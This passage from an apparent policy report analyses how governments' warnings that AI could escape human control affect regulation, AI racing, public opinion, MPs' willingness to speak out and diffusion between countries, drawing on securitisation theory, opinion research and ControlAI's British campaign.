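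Such a speech typically has three parts, according to E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory*: a threat, a point of no return and a way out. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, President François Hollande said that France was at war, that it had to destroy the Islamic State group, and that he had ordered border controls and a state of emergency. The theory doesn't deny that the threat was real. It examines how naming a threat in this way allows leaders to suspend normal politics. Wæver, one of its founders, generally preferred to return issues to normal politics. Some critics reply that a few problems, such as climate change, are serious enough to need emergency treatment.

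By the theory's definitions, Burnham made a securitising move at most. His warning had all three parts: the threat was AI that builds itself, the point of no return was the tipping point, and the way out was the Manchester Compact. But the compact is to be negotiated in the ordinary way, and the cabinet committee he set up is a normal part of British government. He also spoke in public to MPs who could question him, and he had AISI's letter published.

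Critics can also cite the history of AISI. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced its new name, the AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said that the institute would work with the defence ministry's laboratory and form a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, said he was "deeply concerned" that bias had been cut from the institute's remit, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. In a written statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle said that the institute had always focused on security and that other parts of his department dealt with bias.

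*High vs. Low AGI (2025)* points out that security bodies can also classify information and restrict who takes part. That would be a serious loss, because outside experts have done much of the work on this subject. AISI's published letter suggests this hasn't happened there so far. The institute also changed its name when leaders had mostly stopped talking about catastrophe, so their warnings are unlikely to have caused the change.

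### Dangerous, and to be built here

Securitisation could also speed up an AI race, because a government that calls AI a matter of survival has a reason to get it first. *Mutually Assured Deregulation (2025)* argues that policymakers who treat AI leadership as a matter of national security create "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation". AI companies have adopted this argument. Amazon, for example, told the US government in 2025 that policies favouring "technological dynamism and open markets" best served the country's economic and security interests.

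British ministers have often warned about AI while urging Britain to compete in it. Kyle's written statement warned that risks might come "from the models themselves", then ended by urging democratic countries to "maintain our leadership in AI". On the day he renamed AISI, he also announced an agreement, arranged by a new Sovereign AI unit, to use Anthropic's technology in public services and science. That September, in *Peter Kyle’s Mansion House Speech 2025*, he called AI the "defining competitive advantage of this century", compared the competition with the Cold War race to make microchips, and said that Britain "must think like the US, not act like the USSR". Burnham's new committee is meant to "unlock the opportunities" of AI as well as manage it safely. His AI minister answered a question about extinction by arguing for building AI in Britain.

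A government can consistently believe that AI is dangerous and that it should build AI itself. If the technology is coming anyway, it may be safer in the hands of a country with good institutions, but every government can think this of its own country.

The earlier example of two powers shows how the double message could backfire. There, a warning that raised the expected loss *L* from 2 to 5 made holding better than racing against a power that held. But suppose the same warning also convinces the power that AI will decide who leads the world, and so raises the prize for racing alone from 10 to 14. Racing is then worth 9, which is 3 more than holding. Before the warning, the difference was only 2, so the power now has a stronger incentive to race. In this example, a warning encourages racing whenever it raises the prize by more than it raises the expected loss.

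It is doubtful that official warnings have done this. People in Britain were talking about an AI race before the warnings began. The New Statesman's *Could the UK build a national large language AI model* (2023) reports that in February 2023 Adrian Joseph of the telecoms company BT told MPs that Britain was in an "AI arms race" and should invest in its own large language models. Wendy Hall told the same hearing that the country should keep its "foot on the accelerator". In the United States, Donald Trump did not need a warning about loss of control to justify racing China. The Associated Press reports that he has made winning that race a top security priority.

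The response to a warning depends heavily on what the government presents as the threat. If the threat is China, the obvious response is to develop AI faster. If the threat is an AI system that nobody can control, building one sooner doesn't help, and the obvious response is to slow down or cooperate.

### Whether warnings fix policy too early

In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) argue that catastrophe narratives are already "creating political lock-in effects". They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that almost none discussed the chips, money and political conditions that AI development depends on. Many papers gave precise-looking probabilities for events whose likelihood nobody knows how to estimate, and some described a sudden takeover that leaves little time to act. Policymakers who accept such a story may adopt drastic measures before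 they know whether the danger is real, and neglect other problems.

This is a reasonable worry about the papers, but the review did not test whether it had come true in politics. The claim about lock-in appears in the introduction and rests on examples, several of which are weak. One is von der Leyen's speech, and another is SB 1047, a Californian bill that the Center for AI Safety helped to draft. It would have required safety tests and made large developers liable for catastrophic harm, but the governor vetoed it in 2024, so it locked nothing in. The bill also counts against the charge that talk of catastrophe serves the industry, because the industry would have borne the costs. The review also says that ties between technology investors and JD Vance helped to bring existential risk to the centre of American policymaking, but Vance has dismissed such worries in office.

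Governments have found it easy to change course, as Trump did with Joe Biden's executive order and the G7 did in 2025. Older institutions seem to constrain policy more than recent warnings do. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) maps which terms appear close together in official texts on AI from 2023 to 2025. In the EU's texts, the best-connected term was "high risk", which was tied to fundamental rights and to the paperwork required before a product can be sold. The word most closely associated with "safety" was "health" in the EU, "robustness" in the United States and "stability" in China. Each government fitted the new vocabulary into its existing way of regulating.

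The method can't show what the warnings changed, because the texts include laws such as the AI Act that officials had begun drafting years before the warnings. The results do suggest that a speech about extinction is unlikely to determine the shape of regulation by itself. Lock-in would be a more serious danger with a treaty, which is much harder to change than a speech or an executive order.

### The cost of being wrong

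A government that wrongly predicts a catastrophe may be ignored the next time. Storm forecasters face the same problem, but a storm arrives or doesn't within days, so people can learn how often the forecaster is right. The warning that "AI could escape human control" has no date, so the speaker can't be proved wrong but also can't build a record of being right. Bareis and colleagues make a related complaint that the academic literature is unclear about what signs would show that the danger was approaching.

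Dates and probabilities make a warning easier to judge, though not always easy. Suppose the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years is 10%, the lower limit of Evan Hubinger's estimate. Then there is a 90% chance that this won't happen, and his critics will say he was wrong, with little reason. A listener who at first thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 10% or 1% should, after ten years without a catastrophe, lower the chance that 10% was right only from 50% to 48%. If the choice had been between 90% and 1%, the chance that 90% was right would fall from 50% to about 9%. A confident warning should therefore lose much more credibility than a moderate one when no catastrophe happens.

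Voters and newspapers may not be so forgiving, and they often hear a more confident version than the experts gave. AISI's officials wrote that they were "highly uncertain", but Downing Street's summary said "it looks like we could be approaching" the tipping point. Burnham then told MPs, as the Associated Press reported, "We're at the tipping point". If AI does not start to improve itself within a few years, people will probably remember his sentence, and AISI may lose credibility for a claim it did not make.

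A warning can also damage credibility before any forecast fails. Critch and Krueger wrote in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) that sensational media reports had deterred some academics from studying existential risk from AI. Governments need those academics to check whether the warnings are right.

Silence is risky too. If AISI believed that control was at risk and ministers kept quiet, an accident would damage trust in both. A warning that works also looks like a false alarm afterwards, because governments act on it and prevent the catastrophe.

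### What better wording could fix

Burnham could have answered much of this criticism by changing his text. He could have repeated AISI's uncertainty and named the developments that would make the government more worried or less. Setting a date to review the policy would have reduced the risk of committing to it too early. He could also have said which present harms his government would go on regulating, and left the promise of British advantage out of the announcement. To answer the charge that warnings serve industry, he would have needed to propose mandatory duties for companies, which is a matter of policy as much as wording.

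Any official warning has other drawbacks, however well a government words it. Ministers and parliaments have limited time, so when a prime minister puts one subject first, others get less of it. A government that warns the world that AI is powerful enough to cause a catastrophe also tells its rivals that AI is powerful. And if the true risk is 10%, the catastrophe probably won't happen, and the government will have to explain why it was right to give even a carefully stated warning.

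## Whether official statements change what people and politicians will say

Hopes and fears about official warnings both assume that somebody responds to them. An MP who hears the prime minister say that AI may escape human control may come to believe it herself, conclude that more of her colleagues and constituents believe it than she had thought, or start to say in public what she already believed in private.

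To shift the Overton window, official warnings need only change what people are willing to say. That usually depends on what they think others believe, and they can be badly wrong about this. In 1968, for example, most white Americans substantially overestimated how many other white Americans supported racial segregation (Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin 2020, *From Extreme to Mainstream*). An event that corrects this kind of mistake, called pluralistic ignorance, can quickly change what people say, even if nobody changes their mind.

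### How a leader's warning reaches the public

John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) gives the standard account of how private opinion changes. Zaller argued that on subjects far from their own lives, people rely on elite cues, meaning signals from politicians and other authorities. A cue changes a person's opinion only if they receive and accept it. People who follow politics closely receive more cues but are better at spotting and rejecting those from the other side, while people who pay little attention would accept almost any cue but receive very few.

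Some invented numbers illustrate the consequence. Suppose a president warns about AI. If the other party agrees, everyone who hears the warning has a 60% chance of accepting it. If the other party disagrees, the president's supporters still have a 60% chance of accepting it, but the chance for his opponents is 50% if they pay little attention to politics, 30% if they pay some and 5% if they follow it closely. The table gives the share of each group that changes its mind.

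| Attention to politics | Chance of hearing the warning | Persuaded if the parties agree | Opponents persuaded if the parties disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 20% | 12% | 10% |
| Some | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| Close | 90% | 54% | 4.5% |

When the parties disagree, people on the two sides who follow politics closely differ by almost 50 points, while those who pay little attention differ by only 2. Zaller found this pattern in American opinion on the Vietnam War. While leaders of both parties backed the war, well-informed liberals and conservatives both supported it more than poorly informed people did. After the leaders split over the war, well-informed liberals and conservatives also divided.

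Climate change seems to have followed the same pattern. In *Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change* (2012), Robert Brulle, Jason Carmichael and Craig Jenkins combined 74 surveys from 2002 to 2010 into a quarterly measure of American concern. The strongest influences were statements by Democrats in Congress, which raised concern, and Republican votes on environmental bills, which lowered it. Extreme weather had no measurable effect. These are correlations over time, so politicians may partly have been following the public. *Party Cues in the News*, by Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula (2021), found that Democrats' messages about the climate were more common and more consistent in the news than Republicans'. Scepticism among Republican voters grew after the Democrats' messages, so Democrats' warnings may have contributed to it.

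A warning about AI from one party could do the same. Donald Trump has publicly rejected guardrails, so a Republican who follows politics closely now has a reason to discount Democrats who ask for them. Andy Burnham faces less of this danger as long as the other British parties don't take a position against his warning.

Zaller also argued that most people have half-formed and conflicting thoughts on an issue, and that they answer surveys based on whatever comes to mind first. A poll taken the day after a prime minister's warning may therefore show a change that disappears within weeks.

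### Whether voters punish a politician who disagrees with them

Joseph Overton's colleagues thought that politicians who stray outside the window risk losing their seats. In *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes*, Broockman and Butler (2017) tested how voters react when a real politician tells them something they disagree with. They worked with eight Democratic state legislators from one Midwestern state and chose the four positions likely to be least popular in each legislator's district, on subjects such as decriminalising marijuana, the minimum wage and undocumented immigrants. After a telephone survey of voters' views, the legislators wrote to randomly chosen voters on official letterhead. Each letter took a position the recipient did not already share. A week after the letters arrived, interviewers phoned again for what looked like an unrelated survey.

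In the first experiment, in summer 2013, 1,146 voters in one district each had an equal chance of getting a letter or nothing. Interviewers reached 395 of them again. More than half of the letter group remembered receiving something from their legislator that year, compared with 20% of the others. The second experiment, in spring 2014, involved the other seven legislators. Some of their letters argued for the position at length, and others gave hardly any reasons.

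Voters who received a letter were significantly more likely to adopt the legislator's position, and a long argument worked no better than simply stating the position. Voters who had opposed the position learned that their legislator disagreed with them, but they did not think less of the legislator.

This suggests politicians have more freedom than Overton's colleagues supposed, and perhaps more than politicians themselves suppose. It also suggests Burnham could have persuaded some voters without reading out any of AISI's evidence. But the legislature was already debating every one of these positions, so the letters tested unpopular ideas rather than unthinkable ones. Unlike in an election, no opponent wrote to the same voters to attack the legislator. The interviewers also reached fewer than half of the original voters a second time, and those voters were somewhat older than the rest.

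Butler expected larger effects for better-known officials such as the president (Washington University in St. Louis, *Politicians have power to change voters' minds, study shows*, 2014). This was a guess, and Zaller's model gives a reason to doubt it. More people hear a president, but more also know whether he is on their side, and they may reject what he says if he isn't.

### What people think others believe

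A court ruling can change what people think others believe without changing their own opinions. Tankard and Paluck (2017), in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, surveyed 1,063 people five times in the months around the US Supreme Court's June 2015 ruling that same-sex couples could marry. Immediately after the ruling, participants raised their estimates of how many Americans supported same-sex marriage and expected support to keep growing, but their own attitudes did not change. The shift in perception lasted for at least some weeks and appeared among both liberals and conservatives.

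Before the ruling, Tankard and Paluck also ran an experiment with 1,673 people. Participants read an invented expert forecast that the court would probably rule either for or against same-sex marriage, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Supreme Court Ruling on Gay Marriage Changed Perception of Norms* explains. Those who read the favourable forecast thought public support was higher and were also more supportive themselves. That change in personal opinion did not appear after the real ruling. Tankard's explanation was that people's opinions are tied to their other beliefs, such as religious ones, which keep them from changing.

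Private attitudes may still follow in time. Anti-gay bias fell as American states legalised same-sex marriage, and fell faster in states that passed their own laws, according to McGill University's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S*. But states whose residents were already becoming more tolerant were probably more likely to pass such laws.

It is unclear why perceptions changed after the marriage ruling. People may have trusted the court to know where the country was heading, or they may have seen the celebrations. *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, the 2022 ruling that ended the constitutional right to abortion, helped to separate these explanations because most Americans opposed it. In *Effects of a US Supreme Court ruling to restrict abortion rights*, Clark, Paluck and colleagues interviewed both a panel and separate samples before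 a draft of the ruling leaked, after the leak and after the ruling. After the ruling, people's estimates of the share of Americans who supported legal abortion rose by 2.4 percentage points in the panel and 2.0 points in the separate samples. The researchers attribute the rise to the protests and to heavy coverage of polls showing that most people disagreed with the court.

People seem to have learned what others thought more from the public's reaction than from the institution. If newspapers and other party leaders had ridiculed Burnham's warning, MPs could have come to think fear of AI was less respectable than before. Quoting the warning in front of MPs would then have hurt his cause, because everyone would have learned of the ridicule too.

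*Dobbs* also led Republicans to see the court as more legitimate, while its perceived legitimacy among Democrats fell by about 11 points between the first survey and the last. AISI could lose legitimacy in a similar way if people came to associate its judgements with one party.

The law at issue in *Dobbs* banned most abortions after 15 weeks of pregnancy. Before the ruling, people's average estimate of when a fetus can survive outside the womb was above 15 weeks, and afterwards it was below. The ruling apparently moved this factual belief further from the medical evidence without changing people's views on abortion. "AI could escape human control" is also a factual claim that few voters can check. An official statement about AI, correct or not, may therefore change what people believe about the danger more easily than what they want done about it.

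### What people will say in public

Bursztyn and colleagues tested the remaining step, whether people's beliefs about what others think change what they will do in front of them. In 2018 they recruited 1,600 people from the Pittsburgh area, where Trump had won the 2016 vote in the wider metropolitan area but Hillary Clinton had won the county. The researchers could therefore truthfully tell some participants that Trump had won locally and others that Clinton had. They then offered each participant a small payment to let the researchers donate to a strongly anti-immigration organisation. They assured half the participants that their choice would stay anonymous, while the others had reason to think that local people could see it on a website. The table shows how many accepted.

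| | Told that Clinton won locally | Told that Trump won locally |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous choice | 30% | 31% |
| Public choice | 20% | 33% |

News of Trump's victory made no difference to anonymous donations, so it does not seem to have made people more hostile to immigrants. But among people who thought Clinton had won, a third of those who would have donated in private did not do so in public. There was no such gap among those who thought Trump had won. Participants told of Trump's victory also estimated that 50.1% of local voters held anti-immigrant views, while other participants estimated 42.6%. The researchers asked for these estimates after the donation decision, so some people may have adjusted their answer to justify their choice.

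In a second experiment, which studied the people who do the punishing, about 1,800 Democrats decided how to split $2 with somebody who had donated to the same organisation. They gave significantly more to a public donor from an area that Trump had won than to one from an area that Clinton had won. Bursztyn and colleagues argue that someone who donates publicly where the view is popular may only be trying to fit in, so the donation reveals less about what that person thinks.

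The Pittsburgh experiment and the marriage study come closest to testing the claim about the Overton window. Both distinguish what people privately think from what they believe is acceptable, and in both a public event changed only people's beliefs about what is acceptable. After the news about Trump, a Pittsburgh politician who wanted to restrict immigration would have found the window wider, although the same number of people agreed with him.

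The situations in these studies differ considerably from an official warning about AI. An election shows what millions of people chose, while a prime minister's statement shows only what one person is prepared to say. Unlike a warning, a court ruling has legal force. The participants were ordinary citizens with at most a few dollars at stake, whereas an MP who speaks up is risking a career.

The Pittsburgh figures also show that lifting a stigma has a limited effect, since it raised public donations only to about the private level. If 30% of MPs privately feared losing control of AI and 20% would say so, an official warning that worked in the same way would raise the second figure by about 10 percentage points. Any further increase would require persuading MPs who don't already have that fear.

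Expressing worry about AI catastrophe may also carry little stigma. In a July 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, an American group that studies public opinion on AI, 70% of American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But pluralistic ignorance depends on what people think *others* believe, which the poll did not measure. If most politicians already know that voters are worried, a warning does not correct a mistaken belief, and they must have some other reason for staying silent.

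### Messages about AI

Public concern about losing control of AI seems to have been fairly steady while official language went from alarm to silence. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) note that about 60% of people expressed such concern in various polls between 2023 and 2025. They also found that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low throughout, even around the Bletchley summit. They acknowledge that search data are a rough guide to what people care about, but there is no sign here that the first round of official warnings made the public much more interested.

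They think extinction is a poor subject for rousing the public. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each participant answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Jobs scored highest overall, children also did well, and existential risk came last. Most groups ranked existential risk worst or second-worst, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

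This method ranks messages against one another but doesn't measure whether any of them persuades people. The participants did not sign a petition or write to a politician, and nobody measured their opinions before and after. Most of the researchers work for organisations that campaign or advise campaigns, and the result supports the strategy they recommend. The result also applies only partly to official warnings, because those have often mentioned biological weapons and cyberattacks along with loss of control. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially with Trump voters and the oldest participants.

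The finding matters most to campaigners such as ControlAI who want voters to press their representatives about extinction, and less if a warning influences politicians directly. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when the public doesn't rank an issue highly, elites and institutions mostly decide what happens. They see this as a danger because companies lobby those elites, but it also means a minister's statement might influence other politicians even if voters ignore it.

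People who hear the case that AI could cause human extinction at length seem to find it more convincing. The distraction experiments described earlier found small increases in concern after participants read a few headlines. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions.

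About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both surveys. The mean estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of participants gave the same answer both times. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change because participants chose from seven ranges, so the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of the next.

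| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | Participants | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The audience was extremely unusual, since 93% already agreed before Soares spoke that the risk of extinction should be a global priority. The median AI researcher in a 2023 survey put the risk at 5%, though Kestin and Soares asked respondents to assume that companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and the 2023 survey question did not. The study had no comparison group, and Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study. The most useful result is the difference between newcomers and people who already knew the arguments, although both groups were small. It suggests that a warning has the most effect on people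 who haven't heard it before, and therefore that a government's warning will have less effect each time it is repeated.

### What politicians do when somebody asks them

Politicians can also change their minds about AI without hearing from a national leader. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler et al., 2025) reports two surveys of elected officials from American counties, towns and cities, one in spring 2022 and one in May and June 2023, each with just over 500 respondents. ChatGPT was released between the two. The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. It rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, so the gap between the parties halved. The share who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%.

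The second wave ended months before Ursula von der Leyen, Rishi Sunak and the Bletchley signatories gave their warnings, so a large change among politicians came first, as Overton's colleagues would have predicted. The most obvious cause is a product that millions of people could try for themselves. Experts and company heads were also giving warnings that spring. But local officials have no power over frontier AI, and 52% said they did not know enough to make decisions about it. They were also answering a survey rather than speaking in public, and supporting "regulation" is a much weaker position than saying that AI could cause a catastrophe.

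ControlAI's campaign in Britain is better evidence of what politicians will say openly. The fullest account is an Effective Altruism Forum post by lgonza and a co-author. Their assessment is not independent, because both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some of ControlAI's staff founded, and ControlAI commented on a draft. They declare this conflict of interest.

ControlAI began its campaign in December 2024 with about three staff and no contacts in Parliament. By 5 May 2026, 125 lawmakers had signed a statement calling for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. Of these lawmakers, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. The statement says that leading scientists and company heads are concerned about extinction from AI, and that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global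 security. ControlAI held more than 160 meetings with politicians, and about 48.5% of those who were not already supporters signed afterwards.

The post ranks ControlAI at or near the top of nine British campaigns for how quickly they recruited politicians. But the post counts peers and members of devolved legislatures together with MPs, while several of the other campaigns recruited only MPs. The table compares the rates for MPs alone, calculated from the post's figures.

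| Campaign | What it asked MPs to do | MPs | Duration | MPs per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Sign its statement on superintelligence | About 46 | 16 months | 2.9 |
| Zero Hour | Back a climate and nature bill | 192 | 5.5 years | 2.9 |
| People's Pledge | Back a referendum on the EU | 87 | 12 months | 7.3 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | Sign a motion for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 9.8 |
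| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | Sign letters against net-zero policies | About 50 | 3 years | 1.4 |
| Conservative Environment Network | Support broad environmental principles | More than 130 at its peak | 15 years | 0.7 |

By this measure ControlAI was about as fast as Zero Hour and much slower than the People's Pledge or the Big Ask, but it worked under harder conditions. Friends of the Earth had at least 120 staff and got about 200,000 people to write to their MPs. When the People's Pledge began, 61% of the public already wanted a referendum. ControlAI was asking for something hardly any MP had heard of. The comparison was also demanding because lgonza and the co-author chose well-known and relatively successful campaigns. The table leaves out three of the eight campaigns. After 40 years, the charity Results UK counts more than 375 parliamentarians as members of the cross-party groups it works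 with, but the post does not say how many are MPs. The other two, a Greenpeace drive and a campaign on Palestine, collected pledges from voters and local councillors.

Politicians who agree to a meeting about superintelligence are probably more open to the subject than those who refuse, and some might have signed without a briefing, so the 48.5% figure does not show that the briefings changed minds. *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer, 2018) gives good reason to think that briefings can work, since it reports field experiments in which staff briefings and cues from colleagues affected the positions legislators took. ControlAI could measure the effect of its own briefings by choosing at random which politicians to approach first, then comparing their public statements with those of politicians not yet invited.

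The numbers also come largely from ControlAI itself. Andrea Miotti (2026) reports that by March ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers in several countries and more than 90 congressional offices in the United States. He gives a sign-up rate only for Britain, so we can't tell from his figures whether American politicians were as willing to sign up.

The dates suggest that politicians don't need a leader to speak first. All 125 lawmakers signed before Burnham's warning and the Finnish-Norwegian call, during and after the period when warnings had vanished from the main joint statements. The British signatories came from rival parties, and some also backed legislation. In March 2026, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs co-sponsored it, including John McDonnell,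 from the left of the Labour Party, and Desmond Swayne, a Conservative. The Commons had not yet considered it by May.

The warnings of 2023 seem to have prompted few politicians to commit themselves on their own. lgonza and the co-author report that when ControlAI started, a year after Bletchley, Ted Lieu of the US House of Representatives was the only sitting legislator in the world who had signed a statement on extinction from AI, though perhaps nobody had asked the others. Sunak's speech may also have made ControlAI's job easier, because politicians deciding whether to sign could see that a prime minister had already used similar words. The campaign shows that politicians will speak about extinction without a fresh official warning, but not how many would have done so if there had never been one.

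It is also unclear how much backbenchers' willingness to speak affects the government. ControlAI briefed the prime minister's office, but from October 2024 to the end of 2025, ministers held at least 530 meetings on AI with companies and others on the industry's side, and about one with ControlAI, by the post's count.

### A direct test

None of these studies of AI varied whether a government gave the warning. An experiment could do so by showing several groups the same sentence, in which AISI's officials said that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. One group would read that it came from AISI, another that it came from the prime minister, and others that it came from a company head or a campaign group. Researchers would then ask participants to estimate how likely the danger was and what share of other people were worried, and invite some to sign a letter anonymously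 and others to sign it under their own names. If attributing the warning to the prime minister increased only the named signatures, it would have made people more willing to express concern publicly without changing their minds. In the United States, the experiment would also need to vary the speaker's party.

Polls that asked the same question before and after 21 September or 30 November 2026 would be more realistic but harder to interpret, because each statement followed an attack that could have raised concern by itself. It would help to compare people who had heard about an attack and the warning that followed it with people who had heard only about the attack, although the first group probably follows politics more closely.

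ControlAI's records offer another way to test whether official warnings make politicians more willing to speak. If they do, politicians it briefed in December 2026 should have signed at a higher rate than those it briefed in the spring, and the increase should be greatest in Burnham's own party.

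## Whether one government's warning moves other governments

A warning that doesn't move a country's own MPs might still influence other governments. Andy Burnham's change of mind about AI shows how this can happen. According to Enikos, a Greek outlet relaying a Politico report, one British official thought Burnham had no interest in AI when he took office in July 2026. His allies said that many people around him then stressed its importance to him, including Mark Carney, Emmanuel Macron, ministers, intelligence officials and King Charles. The cyberattack on the pensions ministry reportedly convinced him that the matter was serious, and he asked AISI to write down its gravest concerns in time for his appearance before MPs.

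Other leaders were therefore one of several influences on Burnham, and they seem to have influenced him more through private conversation than through joint texts, which he did not sign. His plan to use the G20 also had an earlier source, as Liz Kendall, the previous technology secretary, said the government had discussed making AI the centre of Britain's G20 presidency before Burnham arrived.

### How positions spread

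Political scientists call this kind of influence diffusion. Beth Simmons, Frank Dobbin and Geoffrey Garrett set out the usual classification in *The International Diffusion of Liberalism* (2006). Policies diffuse when a government's choice depends on what other governments chose before it, and this can happen through four channels:

- Coercion: a powerful state or lender uses threats, aid or conditions to change what a policy costs.
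- Competition: a government adopts a policy because its rivals for investment or exports have done so.
- Learning: a government sees what happened elsewhere and changes its beliefs about what works.
- Imitation: a government copies its peers, or states it admires, because the policy has come to seem proper, whether or not it works.

Coercion currently discourages governments from joining rival efforts on AI. The United States leads Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on AI supply chains, while China has founded a World AI Cooperation Organisation. The US State Department has warned that countries "can't be trusted partners in Pax Silica" if they also support a competing vision, according to Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them*. The threat did not stop Kazakhstan, which joined both within about three weeks and later signed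 the Finnish-Norwegian call. Competition also tends to discourage strict rules, because governments want to attract data centres and AI companies.

Learning is the most promising way for a warning to move other governments, but how much they learn depends on where the warning came from. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will escape control, and believes that another government is three times as likely to warn if the danger is real than if it is not. One warning should raise its estimate to 25%. A second, based on separate evidence, should raise it to 50%. But if the second government only repeated what the first had read, the estimate should stay at 25%. In 2023 Ursula von der Leyen and Rishi Sunak quoted the same sentence from the same group of experts, so a third government had little reason to treat these as two separate warnings. AISI tests models itself, so other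 governments should have learned more from Burnham's warning.

When a leader signs within minutes of being asked, imitation is the most likely explanation, though a leader who already agreed would also sign quickly. As with the ferry treaty, all four channels are easy to confuse with governments reacting to the same news.

### When a standard tips

In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink tried to explain why some norms, or shared standards of proper behaviour, spread slowly for years and then very fast. They divided the life of a norm into three stages. In the first, campaigners and a few willing governments try to persuade others, and most governments that change do so because of pressure at home. If enough states adopt the norm, a norm cascade begins, in which other governments adopt it to be seen as respectable, even without a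 domestic campaign. In the last stage, people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it, as they have with women's right to vote in most countries.

"International Norm Dynamics and Political Change" estimates that a norm rarely reaches the tipping point between emerging and spreading rapidly until a third of all states have adopted it. Those states must include some critical ones, without which the norm cannot achieve its purpose. Britain and France were probably critical to the landmine ban because they had made landmines, while a country that had never made or used them was not.

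A simple model, based on the sociologist Mark Granovetter's work on crowds, shows why the beginning of a cascade is hard to interpret. In the model, each of ten governments will warn about AI once a certain number of others have. The first will warn regardless, the second needs one other to have warned, the third needs two, and so on up to the tenth, which needs nine. All ten end up warning. If the second government needs two others instead of one, the first warns and nobody follows, even though only the second government's willingness has changed. A lone warning is therefore weak evidence that other governments disagree with it. But if each critical state will warn only when its rival does, no number of warnings from smaller countries will lead it to do so.

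Finnemore and Sikkink's estimate of a third is rough and comes from a small number of cases. They also counted governments that adopted a standard, which takes more than signing a warning.

### Experts who advise several governments at once

Governments can also reach the same position because they listen to the same experts. Peter Haas called networks of such experts "epistemic communities" in a 1992 article. Their members agree on what causes a problem, how to test claims about it and roughly what governments should do. Ministers rely on these experts most when unsure what their country's interests are.

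Haas himself studied pollution in the Mediterranean. In the early 1970s Algeria suspected that environmental rules were a way for richer countries to hold back its industry. The UN Environment Programme helped to fund marine laboratories around the sea, and scientists connected with them took posts in national governments. Algeria and Egypt came to support the clean-up, and in 1980 the Mediterranean states agreed a protocol on pollution from land, which mattered most to countries that were building factories. Haas found that governments supported the clean-up most strongly where the scientists had gained influence over policy. But governments may have hired marine scientists because they had already decided to take pollution seriously.

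Governments are trying to create a community of this kind through the AI safety institutes. Sunak announced Britain's institute on 26 October 2023, and the United States announced its own six days later. Japan followed in February 2024 and Singapore in May, and South Korea and Canada opened theirs in November. At the Seoul summit, governments agreed to link the institutes, and Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, said that "other nations followed this call to arms", according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 10 nations and EU recommit to safe inclusive AI*.

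Donelan's claim gives Britain too much credit for the American institute, since no government designs an institute in six days. It is more convincing for the later institutes, whose governments could see that companies had let a public body test their models. Governments that acted for that reason would have been learning from Britain. However, some may mainly have wanted a part in international discussions. Singapore gave the new title to an existing research centre, which is an easy way to join and looks more like imitation. One could distinguish learning from imitation by checking whether the later institutes copied what had worked in Britain, such as hiring engineers at salaries closer to the industry's, or only the name.

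The institutes' network set out to reach a "common technical understanding" of the risks, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*. This aim resembles the shared expert understanding that Haas described. But the network's members are public employees whose governments can redirect them, as the American and British governments did in 2025, and China was not among the founders. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a broader body. It published a brief on loss of human control on the day Finland and Norway launched their call, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). Experts still disagree widely about how likely that loss is, so the panel has a harder task than scientists who could measure sewage in seawater.

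Other governments copied Britain's institute more readily than they adopted the warning that came with it in 2023. New institutes opened in late 2024, but within months leaders had stopped mentioning catastrophe in their joint statements.

### The nuclear ban: many states, none of them nuclear

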